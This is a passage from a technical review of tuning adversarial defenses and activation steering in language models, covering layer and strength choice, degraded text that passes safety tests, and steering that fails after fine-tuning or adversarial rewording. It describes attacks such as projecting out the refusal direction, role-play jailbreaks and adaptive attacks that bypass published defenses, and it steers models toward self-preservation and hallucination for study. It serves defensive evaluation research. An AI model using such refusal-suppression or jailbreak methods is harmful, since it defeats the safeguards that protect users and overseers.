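Gradually raising the learning rate or the strength of the training attack at the start of training changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point. Ending the attack on each training image early, a popular trick, raised ordinary accuracy from 82.5% to as much as 86.6%. It looked harmless under 10-step PGD, a weak attack, where accuracy stayed within a point, but the same network lost about 2.5 points under AutoAttack. A developer who tunes a defense against a weak attack will tend to choose settings that trade real robustness for something else, such as ordinary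 accuracy.

Even the value of early stopping depends on the training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that when networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the best stopping point came after fewer than 90 of 400 rounds. Once 20 million computer-generated images were added, the best network came at the end of training, and stopping early no longer brought a significant gain.

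### The defenses that lasted

On CIFAR-10, re-tuning the defense in these studies changed robust accuracy by a few points, up to about eight. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where two released models lost 23 and 32 points when Rice and colleagues kept training them. Re-tuning the attack changed robust accuracy by 30 points or more for the worst defenses and by almost nothing for the best. Adversarial training is the main defense that held up. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its robust accuracy below what its inventors had claimed. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, a small drop for a defense that people had been attacking for almost three years. The most robust models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 all used variations of adversarial training.

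Certified defenses lasted because they come with a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the label of a particular image, so the result does not depend on how well anyone tuned an attack. The certified share of images is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two are sometimes close. For one MNIST model, the certified share was 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

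The guarantees for large photographs are much weaker. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet by building on a classifier that handles random noise well. The guarantee holds only if the square root of the summed squared changes is below 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a change of about a third of one brightness level per value. Adversarial logit pairing was claimed to protect against changes of 16 levels.

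Models with lasting robustness are also less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models. *VanillaBench* finds that this gap is smaller for recent robust models than for early ones but still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

Language-model defenses have since failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve of them, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

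## Choosing the layer and strength for activation steering

The image defenses failed mainly because other researchers changed the attack's settings, whereas activation steering is very sensitive to the developer's own settings, above all which layer's activations are changed and how strongly. A poor choice can leave the model's behavior unchanged or ruin its text, and ruined text sometimes scores well on a safety test.

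### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of texts that differ in one behavior, such as a reply that flatters the user and a reply to the same message that doesn't. The developer runs the model on both groups, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

v = average(h⁺) − average(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations from texts that show the behavior and h⁻ for those from texts that don't. While the model runs, the software replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

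h′ = h + αv

A positive strength α pushes the model towards the behavior and a negative one pushes it away. The developer can also *project out* the direction, which removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

Projection has no strength to choose.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two requests that the model refuses give the activations (5, 6) and (3, 4), and two that it answers give (2, 2) and (0, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is v = (3, 4). A harmful request that the model would wrongly answer gives h = (2, 1).

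To see where steering moves this activation, it helps to have a scale. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use one on which the average of the first group lies at +1 and the average of the second at −1. With m as the midpoint between the averages, an activation's position is

κ = 2 (h − m) · v / (v · v)

| Change | h′ | Position κ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | −0.76 |
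| α = 0.1 | (2.3, 1.4) | −0.56 |
| α = 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 0.24 |
| α = 1 | (5, 5) | 1.24 |
| α = 10 | (32, 41) | 19.24 |
| Project out v | (0.8, −0.6) | −1.56 |

Steering fails if the strength is too low or too high. The two refused requests lie at 0.44 and 1.56. At a strength of 0.1, the activation still lies among the answered requests, and the model will probably answer. At 1, it lies among the refused ones. At 10, it is about twelve times as far out as any refused request. The later layers weren't trained on activations like this, so their output tends to become incoherent.

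The last row shows why projection suits some purposes and not others. Projecting out a direction for flattery should make a model less flattering, but projecting out the refusal direction makes it comply with harmful requests, and people use this as an attack.

α means little by itself because the size of the step also depends on the length of v. In the example, v has length 5. A developer who first shrinks v to length 1 needs a strength of 5 to get the same step that a strength of 1 gave before. This is one reason some papers report a best strength of 0.4 and others report 15.

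Deshpande and colleagues steered models into misbehaving to make training data for detectors, and tested both raw steering vectors and the same vectors scaled to length 1. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, a detector trained on data from prompting had an AUROC of 0.739. Steering with the raw vectors gave 0.653 to 0.667 across seven strengths from 0.4 to 1.0. The scaled vectors gave up to 0.781 and beat prompting at four of the seven strengths. A team that tested only the raw vectors would have concluded that steering doesn't work for this purpose.

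### The rest of the catalogue

Layer and strength are only two of the choices. Deshpande and colleagues' catalogue of fourteen settings, which take up fifteen rows in their table, covers the whole procedure:

| Stage | Setting | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | How to match the two groups | At random |
| Pairs | Number of pairs | 128 |
| Pairs | Model | OLMo-2, with 7 or 32 billion parameters |
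| Vector | Method for computing v | Four methods, compared |
| Vector | That method's own settings | As in the original papers |
| Vector | Where in the network to read activations | After each layer |
| Vector | Which token to read | Last token of the input |
| Steering | Operation | Add αv |
| Steering | Where in the network to intervene | After each layer |
| Steering | Layers to steer | All, or one |
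| Steering | Dimensions to steer | All |
| Steering | Strength | Ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Steering | Adjusting the strength to each prompt | No |
| Steering | Which tokens to steer | The last one, at every step |
| Steering | Sampling | Temperature 1.0, one reply of 256 tokens |

Even two reasonable values for each row would give 32,768 combinations, so most papers sweep the layer and the strength and copy the other values from earlier work.

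Some of the copied settings matter a lot. Hundia and colleagues built steering vectors for five behaviors from full replies and varied which tokens' activations they used. They steered towards bad behavior to test how well steering works. When they averaged the activations over all tokens of a reply, the best layer and strength raised Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination score from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used only the reply's last token, the best layer and strength reached 0.39, so a developer who had copied that setting could have swept layers without coming near 0.98.

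Researchers also have to choose which layers to sweep. *SteeringSafety* searches from a quarter to four-fifths of the way through the model, or roughly layers 8 to 25 in a 32-layer model. Hundia and colleagues searched layers 10 to 31. Both cite earlier work in which other layers did worse. But Deshpande and colleagues got one of their better results at layer 6, which neither search would have included.

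Developers can avoid choosing a layer by steering every layer at once, as Deshpande and colleagues did in their main experiments. For answers unfaithful to their source text, all-layer steering with the raw vectors gave an AUROC of 0.693 at a strength of 0.4, as good as the result at layer 6. But at a strength of 0.7 it gave 0.605, slightly worse than prompting, so developers still depend just as much on a strength sweep.

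### Broken text that looks safe

Raising the steering strength usually produces more of the intended behavior but worse text. Deshpande and colleagues measured this at ten strengths. When they steered the smaller model with raw vectors for hallucination, strength correlated at 0.77 with how clearly the replies showed hallucination and at −0.90 with how coherent they were. Stronger steering also made the replies less varied.

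The danger for safety work is that many tests do not distinguish a broken reply from a safe one. The clearest case is V-Steer, the method from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that amplifies an operator's instructions over a user's conflicting ones. When a model processes a prompt, it stores a *value vector* for each token, which it uses in processing later tokens. V-Steer rescales these stored vectors instead of adding a new one. It multiplies those of the operator's instruction by 1 + γ₊ and those of the conflicting instruction by 1 − γ₋. With the defaults, γ₊ = 2.5 and γ₋ = 0.75, the operator's values become three and a half times as large and the conflicting values shrink to a quarter of their size.

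These are scores for Llama-3.1-8B with the suppression held at its default:

| Boost γ₊ | Follows the operator's rules | Classification | Resists hijacking | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 78.1 | 96.7 | 38.3 | 42.2 |
| 2.5 | 91.8 | 86.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| 3.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 43.8 |
| 3.5 | 80.3 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 41.3 |
| 4.0 | 75.7 | 23.3 | 90.0 | 37.1 |

A boost of 4.0 gives the best score on the hijacking tests, but at that setting the model gets fewer than a quarter of the classification tasks right. The hijacking score is high because the model produces the degenerate text mentioned earlier. In one of the tests, the operator forbids the phrase "Access Granted" and the user tries to make the model write it, so a model that can no longer write sentences passes.

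Classification requires a particular correct answer, so nonsense fails. The rule-following tasks fall in between. One of them forbids commas, which garbled text may well avoid, and this could partly explain why the rule-following score is still 75.7 at a boost of 4.0. With only 30 samples per task, differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse in classification is far too large to be chance.

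A high average across tasks can hide losses on most of them. The highest average in the full grid is 44.8, at a boost of 3.0 and a suppression of 1.0. That setting scores lower than the default on six of the nine tasks and the same on a seventh. Only the two safety tasks improve, hijacking by 18 points and resistance to leaking secrets by 3, but these gains outweigh all the losses. Some of that gain may be real, since classification is still at 80%, but someone has to read the replies to confirm it.

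The same kind of error can also occur in the opposite direction. Hundia and colleagues steered a model to make it hallucinate, and their judge, another language model, sometimes scored nonsense as hallucination. They therefore had the judge rate fluency separately on a scale from 0 to 2, using a rubric from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods. They kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 replies scored at least 1. Most combinations broke either very few replies or a large majority of them, so Hundia and colleagues expect that a slightly different cutoff would have excluded nearly the same combinations, though they did not test this.

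A cutoff works well when text breaks down suddenly. When it declines gradually, Deshpande and colleagues suggest tuning for the harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and variety. Suppose a setting scores 0.9 on steering success and variety but 0.1 on coherence. The ordinary average is 0.63, while the harmonic mean is 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.9), or about 0.25. In their experiments, the harmonic mean of all three tracked the usefulness of the steered text more consistently than steering success and coherence did.

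Stronger steering with V-Steer can also lower a model's knowledge scores, even within the method's working range. Its simplest version, which boosts everything the operator wrote and suppresses everything the user wrote, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6 at the default settings. Reducing the suppression to 0.25 raised the score to 64.2, but the model then followed the operator's side of a conflict 60.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% at the default and 6.8% without steering. The best setting depends on how much knowledge the operator will give up for obedience, which a sweep cannot determine.

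### SteeringSafety's search

*SteeringSafety* applies the grid search described earlier to five methods, which makes it the fairest comparison of the group. It chooses the settings on a validation split and reports results on other data.

The search checks for side effects with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The benchmark runs the steered and unsteered models on harmless instructions, compares their probabilities for the next token, and discards any combination with an average divergence above 0.1. The divergence is about 0.1 if, for example, the unsteered model is evenly split between two words and the steered one is split 71 to 29. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, the check takes little compute, but it can miss text that starts well and breaks down later.

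Without this check, the search picked settings that suppressed refusals and reduced hallucination more effectively, but side effects often more than doubled. *SteeringSafety* measures side effects as *entanglement*, the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets that steering did not target. This measure can obscure a single large change. If steering shifts one of sixteen such datasets by 40 points and leaves the others unchanged, the entanglement is only 10.

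Three of the five methods, DIM, ACE and CAA, use the difference of means. DIM projects it out at every layer, so its "layer" is only where the search found the direction. ACE projects it out at one layer and then adds a correction. CAA adds it to the tokens after the instruction. PCA and LAT use the direction in which the contrasting activations vary most, which PCA adds at one layer and LAT adds at a series of layers. The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for Llama-3.1-8B, so higher is better and a negative number means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

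| Method | Suppressing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 6.70 | 0.30 | 5.61 |
| ACE | 7.91 | 0.33 | 4.19 |
| CAA | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.26 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| LAT | −0.29 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

A different method scores best in each column, even with layer and strength tuned for every method and target. LAT ranks last for bias on this model but first on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with ratios of 7.05 and 8.37. LAT did not reduce bias by much, so those high ratios are largely due to its small side effects. The choice of method is effectively another setting that a developer has to tune.

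The first column measures an attack that suppresses refusals. *SteeringSafety* tests this because researchers developed these methods mainly for that purpose, and it omits steering towards refusal because that tends to make a model refuse everything. The results therefore provide little evidence about the kind of refusal steering that He and colleagues tried.

*SteeringSafety* also tests *conditional steering*, which steers only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored pattern. For suppressing refusals, this was as effective as the unchecked search, with side effects almost as low as those of the checked search. It did worse for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to the ordinary instructions used for calibration, so steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering makes the choice of strength less critical for harmless prompts but adds a similarity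 threshold to set.

### Which data the choice rests on

Steering papers can choose settings on separate data, on the test data, or without saying how. Five recent ones used separate data for at least their main settings:

| Source | Settings chosen | Data used to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| *SteeringSafety* | Layer and strength | A validation split |
| *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* | Boost and suppression | 30 synthetic prompts |
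| *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* | Largest rotation angle for each kind of harm | 50 unsafe prompts per kind and 200 safe ones |
| Hundia and colleagues | Layer and strength | 50 questions or 32 prompts per behavior |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Strength and other design choices | 100 prompts per behavior |

Among the papers discussed so far, only He and colleagues chose their range of strengths using the same prompts on which they reported results. Six papers are too few to show how common either practice is, but they suggest that tuning on test data is not the main weakness of current steering research.

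A bigger concern is that some of the choices rest on very little data. If a setting succeeds on 80% of prompts, its score on 30 of them has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a developer comparing two settings whose true success rates differ by 5 points will often pick the worse one. This makes the method look slightly worse than it could, and another team repeating the search with 30 other prompts may choose different settings. It doesn't inflate the reported score as selection on the test set does, because the test data are separate.

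### A method that helped at every layer

The best evidence against the idea that steering needs a precisely chosen layer comes from CAM-Steer, the method in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* It works with seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and has a separate direction for each. For every prompt, it estimates the risk of each kind from the activation, combines the directions in proportion to those risks, and rotates the activation towards the result:

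h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · z + sin θ · d)

Here z is h scaled to length 1, and d is the combined direction, also of length 1 and perpendicular to z. The angle θ replaces the strength. It grows with the estimated risk, up to a limit chosen for each kind of harm, and is zero when the risk is zero. Rotation keeps the activation at its original length, so it can't produce a change in length like the one that gave (32, 41) in the earlier example.

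The search for the limits first picked one angle for each model from seven candidates between 15° and 150°, then adjusted it for each kind of harm:

| Model | Layer | Chosen limits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 120° for hate, 150° for the other six |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 22.5° to 45° |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 60° or 75° |

The best strength for one model is thus several times that for another, even on a scale that doesn't depend on vector length. Six of Qwen's seven limits were also the highest angle allowed, so the search might have chosen larger angles if it could. The search ranked settings by how many harmful requests the model defended against, and penalized strong rotations only to break ties. A rotation of 150° reverses most of the original activation. Qwen probably tolerates this because CAM-Steer changes only the last token of the prompt, at one layer, and leaves the model's record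 of all the other tokens intact.

The fine adjustments mattered little. Replacing each model's seven limits with their average lowered the share of harmful requests defended against by 0.9 points for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama, and did not change it for Gemma. Using the same angle for every risky prompt, whatever its estimated risk, lowered the share more, by 4.8 points for Qwen, 4.6 for Llama and 1.0 for Gemma.

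The layer test moved the intervention through the layers of Qwen3-8B and kept all other settings fixed. The average defense rate stayed above the unsteered model's 86.4% at every layer, although results for individual kinds of harm varied more. This is a stronger result than a sweep with re-tuning at each layer would be, because a developer who picked the wrong layer would also have chosen the angles for that layer.

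The sweep covers only Qwen, which was already fairly safe and gained about 7 points from steering. Llama gained 20 points with much smaller angles, and nobody has shown that its gain depends as little on the layer. The sweep also reports only defense rates, and V-Steer's results are a reason to check the quality of the replies at each layer before concluding that all the layers work. There is good evidence about quality at the chosen layer, where none of the prompts from six tests of ordinary ability triggered any steering in Qwen, so its scores on those tests could not change.

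Keeping the activation's length constant can't explain all of the method's success. When a version of the method added the direction and then restored the original length, its defense rate was 5.8 points lower on Qwen and 6.9 points lower on Llama.

### Predicting the layer from geometry

Most methods still need a layer sweep, and Hundia and colleagues tried to shorten it. Their idea is that steering should work best at a layer where the two groups of training examples are clearly apart. They measure this with the *discriminability index*, d′, which earlier work had used to predict which behaviors respond to steering at all. It is the distance between the two groups' averages on the κ scale divided by the typical spread within a group:

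d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √( ½ (var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)) )

The averages lie at +1 and −1 by construction, so the numerator is always 2 and d′ depends only on the spread. In the two-dimensional example, the refused requests lie at 0.44 and 1.56 and the answered ones at −0.44 and −1.56. Each group has a spread of 0.56, so d′ is 2 / 0.56, or about 3.6. At a layer where the groups had twice that spread and overlapped, d′ would be 1.8. The calculation uses activations that the developer has already recorded to build v, so it takes almost no extra compute.

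Hundia and colleagues tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on five behaviors: sycophancy, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, self-preservation, and *corrigibility*, or willingness to be corrected. A full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each model and behavior. They compared the full sweep with two shortcuts. The first steers only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes 5 runs. The second tries the three layers with the highest d′ and keeps the setting that performs best on validation data, which takes 15. The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut achieved.

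| How they built the vector | Highest layer | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| From the letter of a multiple-choice answer | 83% | 97% |
| From the average over a full reply | 89% | 100% |
| From the last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| From the last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

On multiple-choice questions, the highest layer fell a median of 4 percentage points short of the best layer, and the best of three layers fell 2 points short. With 50 test questions, those gaps equal two questions and one question, so this test shows little difference between trying three layers and running the full sweep.

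Some individual results were much worse than the medians. With vectors from the last token before the reply, the full sweep raised Llama's hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.97, but the best of the three layers reached only 0.60. With vectors averaged over the reply, which gave the most reliable results, the full sweep raised Llama's score for the survival wish from 0.23 to 0.76, while the best of the three reached 0.50. A developer who relied on d′ in these cases would have concluded that the behavior is hard to steer, with no sign that a better layer existed.

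Hundia and colleagues compared their shortcuts only with the full sweep. A fixed layer in the middle of the model, or three layers picked at random, might also have recovered much of the improvement, especially if many layers work about equally well, as they seem to for CAM-Steer. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the shortcuts' success is due to d′. The index also can't be used to choose the strength, so the shortcuts still require testing all five values at each layer and, with free text, running the fluency check.

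They hoped to use the same geometry to tell whether steering had worked on a single reply, without a judge. After steering, they ran the unsteered model over the finished text and checked whether κ was positive. On multiple-choice questions, this check matched the actual answers almost perfectly for three behaviors, each with a highest d′ of about 5 to 10. It did little better than chance for sycophancy and the survival wish, where the highest d′ was 1.7 to 2.5. With free text, the results varied widely between models and behaviors, so a developer who steers real conversations still has to judge the replies.

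## Whether tuned steering survives new prompts and further training

When a developer finds a good steering layer and strength, those settings are only known to work for the weights and prompts tested. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested the effect of changing the weights. They steered three models towards safe replies, fine-tuned them on harmless data, and applied the same steering again without adjusting it. In one model, the layer that had looked better before fine-tuning was far worse afterwards.

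### Harmless fine-tuning

Flow steering was the most effective steering method in the study. It trains a small neural network to move the activations at one layer from values typical of unsafe replies towards values typical of safe ones. Guan and colleagues tried four layers between about 50% and 90% of the way through each model and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate on 64 harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 16, the earliest of the four.

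Guan and colleagues ran a wider sweep only after fixing the settings for their main results. In that sweep, layer 8 looked better than layer 16, with a lower attack success rate (26.6% against 35.6%) and fewer refusals of harmless requests (12% against 23%). The sweep had used a reduced training budget, so they retrained the layer-8 version on the full 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They then tested both layers before and after fine-tuning the model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers.

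The table gives the success rate of a role-play attack on all three models:

| Model and steering | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 16.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 7.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 23.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chosen layer | 11.8% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, none | 83.3% | 84.9% |
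| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chosen layer | 65.2% | 78.0% |

After the fine-tuning, steering Llama at layer 8 was much worse than not steering it. The opposite happened at layer 16, where steering barely helped against this attack at first but lowered its success rate by 29 points after fine-tuning had weakened the model.

The scores from before fine-tuning could not have shown that layer 8 would fail afterward. Layer 8 had the lower attack success rate and fewer needless refusals, so any sensible rule based on those scores would have picked it. The scores measure how the original weights respond to steering. Fine-tuning changes both the activations that reach the steered layer and what later layers do with the result, so nobody can measure how the new weights respond until they exist. Guan and colleagues do not explain why layer 8 in particular failed.

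Each Llama result comes from a single training run. In a related experiment, the attack success rate under flow steering varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so layer 16's improvement of 5.4 points may be chance, though layer 8's rise of 63.5 points is too large to be. Layer 16's result doesn't prove that a careful search finds durable settings, because the same search was used to pick the layer for Qwen2.5-14B, where steering failed almost completely. Layer 16 also got worse under a second attack, which uses an instruction to avoid the language of refusal. That attack's success rate rose from 14.4% to 25.9%.

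Testing with plain harmful requests would not have revealed the problem either. On the steered Qwen2.5-14B, these requests succeeded 1.9% of the time before the fine-tuning and 0.3% after it, while the role-play attack's success rate rose to almost 100%.

Safety training that changes the weights can fail in the same way. Guan and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, the harmless fine-tuning raised the role-play attack's success rate from 6.7% after DPO to 86.9%. On Llama, the rate rose only from 0% to 2.9%.

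Developers can also build steering into the weights by subtracting a direction from the matrices that write to the model's activations. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this to five models in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* to suppress refusal, which is easy to measure, and then trained the models further. Steering cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions raised it to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. After reinforcement learning on other data, the rate was 7%. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves steering better.

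Further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights, even in models that had gone back to refusing, so something other than the edit's reversal must have brought the refusals back. A developer who inspected the weights to check that the steering had survived would have found the edit almost intact and wrongly concluded that the model still behaved as steered.

### Reworded questions and new tasks

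Even if the weights stay the same, users will phrase their requests differently from the prompts a developer used to compute the steering vector. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, computed vectors from curated yes-or-no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness. They then used three programs to reword the test questions by swapping in synonyms, altering characters or replacing words, while roughly preserving the meaning.

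In the main result, Qwen3-14B steered with a difference-of-means vector for conscientiousness gave the conscientious answer a probability of 0.87 on the original questions and 0.21 on the reworded ones. This drop exaggerates the weakness of steering. The programs searched for rewordings that lowered the steered model's probability and stopped once it fell below 0.3, so the stopping rule partly determined the final value. Le and Le also don't report the unsteered model's probability on the reworded questions, only the 0.81 it gave on the original ones. Much of the drop may therefore come from the model's own sensitivity to wording.

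Another of their measures avoids this problem by comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same question. In the same example, steering pushed the answer in the intended direction on 90% of the original questions but only 41% of the reworded ones. For one self-improvement vector, the share fell from 74% to 10%. These are still worst cases, because the rewordings were selected to break the steering and a user's typos wouldn't be. On the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, many shares were near 50% both before and after rewording, so the steering was often unreliable even on the original questions.

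Rewording the training questions can also lead to a worse choice of layer. Le and Le used LayerNavigator, which scores layers by how clearly and consistently the two groups of training examples separate, much like the discriminability index in the previous section. For the conscientiousness vector, it chose a layer one away from the best with the original questions and 15 away with the reworded ones. In a few other cases, rewording improved the choice.

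A change of task can weaken steering even without an adversary. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tuned vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or rhyme, on short questions and then used them to write summaries and emails. Many traits were weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries, though a few were stronger. Different judges scored the answers to the questions and the writing tasks on different scales, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

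*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a steering vector's effect depended mainly on the data it was applied to, and much less on the data it came from. Vectors from every dataset in the comparison worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A developer who sees a weak effect on a new task may therefore gain little by recomputing the vector from other prompts.

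### Adversarial prompts

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tests steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Its rule for choosing the steering strength penalizes compliance with harmful requests, and the five steering methods also learned from examples of proper refusals. But all the harmful requests used for tuning were plain.

The next table gives an automatic judge's safety scores on harmful requests, where 1 is fully safe. It shows each change as a range across the five methods.

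| Model | Plain, unsteered | Change | Adversarial, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

The models mostly stayed safe on plain requests. They also kept most of their general knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency, though one method badly damaged Qwen. When the same kind of request came with text designed to get around refusals, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Three of the four models were already weak against such prompts, and steering made them weaker.

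Activations in Qwen2.5-7B suggest why. Harmful requests with adversarial wording produced activations close to those of harmless requests. Suppose a plain harmful request lies at +1 on the κ scale from the previous section, a disguised one lies at +0.2, and the model refuses anything above zero. Steering that lowers both by 0.5 leaves the plain request at +0.5, which the model still refuses, but moves the disguised one to −0.3, which it answers. A validation set of plain requests would show no loss of safety. The actual evidence is a two-dimensional picture of activations at one layer, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

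Steering a model for a trait unrelated to refusal can also change its resistance to attacks. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination, and tested them on 100 harmful requests using two simple attacks. They chose layers by how well steering controlled the trait on harmless prompts, as a developer would. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without an attack, the changes were typically below 15 points.

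It is hard to predict from a trait's meaning how steering towards it will affect safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect. But steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made attacks less successful, while also causing many more refusals of harmless requests. The effect is roughly linear from negative to positive steering strengths, so a developer who steers a model away from such prejudice could make it easier to attack.

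Li and colleagues found that the angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly a vector affected one of the attacks, but it explained almost none in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. A developer can calculate this similarity before running any attacks and use it as a warning sign.

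Removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction helped less than expected from that correlation. In the five larger models, it reduced the average change in attack success by about 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

### Other models

Researchers often report results for steering methods on only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-tested three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. None was designed to make models refuse harmful requests, but they depend on choices of layer and strength similar to those in refusal steering.

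DoLa aims to make answers more factual by favoring words whose probability grows from an earlier layer to the last. The original results covered only first-generation Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 26% to 32%. They then tried nine other models, choosing the best settings for each. One improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

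The researchers acknowledge that this search was incomplete. DoLa needs a set of candidate layers, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of layers. They tried four sets and tuned the method's other setting only for the best one. They think an untested combination is unlikely to work on the newer models, because results hardly differed between the four sets. They also found a reason for DoLa's failure. In several models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing that layer with earlier ones does little to identify the right answer.

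Re-tuning gives more encouraging results for function vectors, which are meant to make a model do a task, such as translating a word, without seeing examples. Da Silva and colleagues counted how often a vector reached at least 90% of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in its prompt. Vectors did so in 20% of model and task combinations with settings close to the original ones, and in 52% after a search over strength and the number of model components used to build the vector.

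Tuning for each model more than doubled the success rate, to 52%, but almost half the cases still fell short. The 52% is also optimistic, because it uses the best score from a large grid on the same 50 test items. In 24% of the cases, even the best settings gave less than half the accuracy that examples did.

Steering vectors transfer better between closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between general, instruction-following and mathematical versions of the same model.

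In the pairs that *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports for base models, a borrowed vector gave 28% to 74% of the gain from the model's own vector. That makes it a useful starting point, but a developer who relied on it for safety would lose at least a quarter of the effect.

### Re-tuning after each change

Developers could choose the settings again whenever something changes, which usually takes little computation. Subbiah and colleagues tried at most 21 combinations of layer and strength for each trait, with five questions per combination, or about 105 short replies. Guan and colleagues' search for a layer took 256 replies per model, although flow steering also requires training a new network for each candidate layer.

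Good test data takes more work to obtain. A hyperparameter search that used only plain requests would have missed the failures in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, whose adversarial test used 2,500 prompts for each steered model. A developer who re-tunes also needs harmless requests to catch needless refusals, and a judge that can accurately score the replies to all of these prompts.

It is also unclear how much of steering's lost effect re-tuning would restore. When Le and Le computed new vectors from reworded questions, two of their four methods regained some of their effect, mainly on the larger models, but LayerNavigator often failed to select the layer where the new vectors worked best. Guan and colleagues deliberately left the steering unchanged after fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether a new search would have restored the effect at layer 8. Glass and colleagues recommend steering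 while the model runs, where possible, because a developer can then recompute the vector after each round of training. They did not test this, and they suspect that steering again along the old direction would not work once a behavior has returned through a different mechanism.

To prepare for some changes, developers could fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless data before release and compare all the candidate layers on that copy. In Guan and colleagues' case, this comparison would have favored layer 16. However, it covers only the kind of fine-tuning the developers tested.

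Re-tuning can't help with changes that the developer never sees. Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on private data, and the developer has no access to the new weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can re-tune the steering after every fine-tuning job. But it can't tune against adversarial prompts that nobody has written yet, and *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* warns that tuning on known prompts may not protect against new ones.

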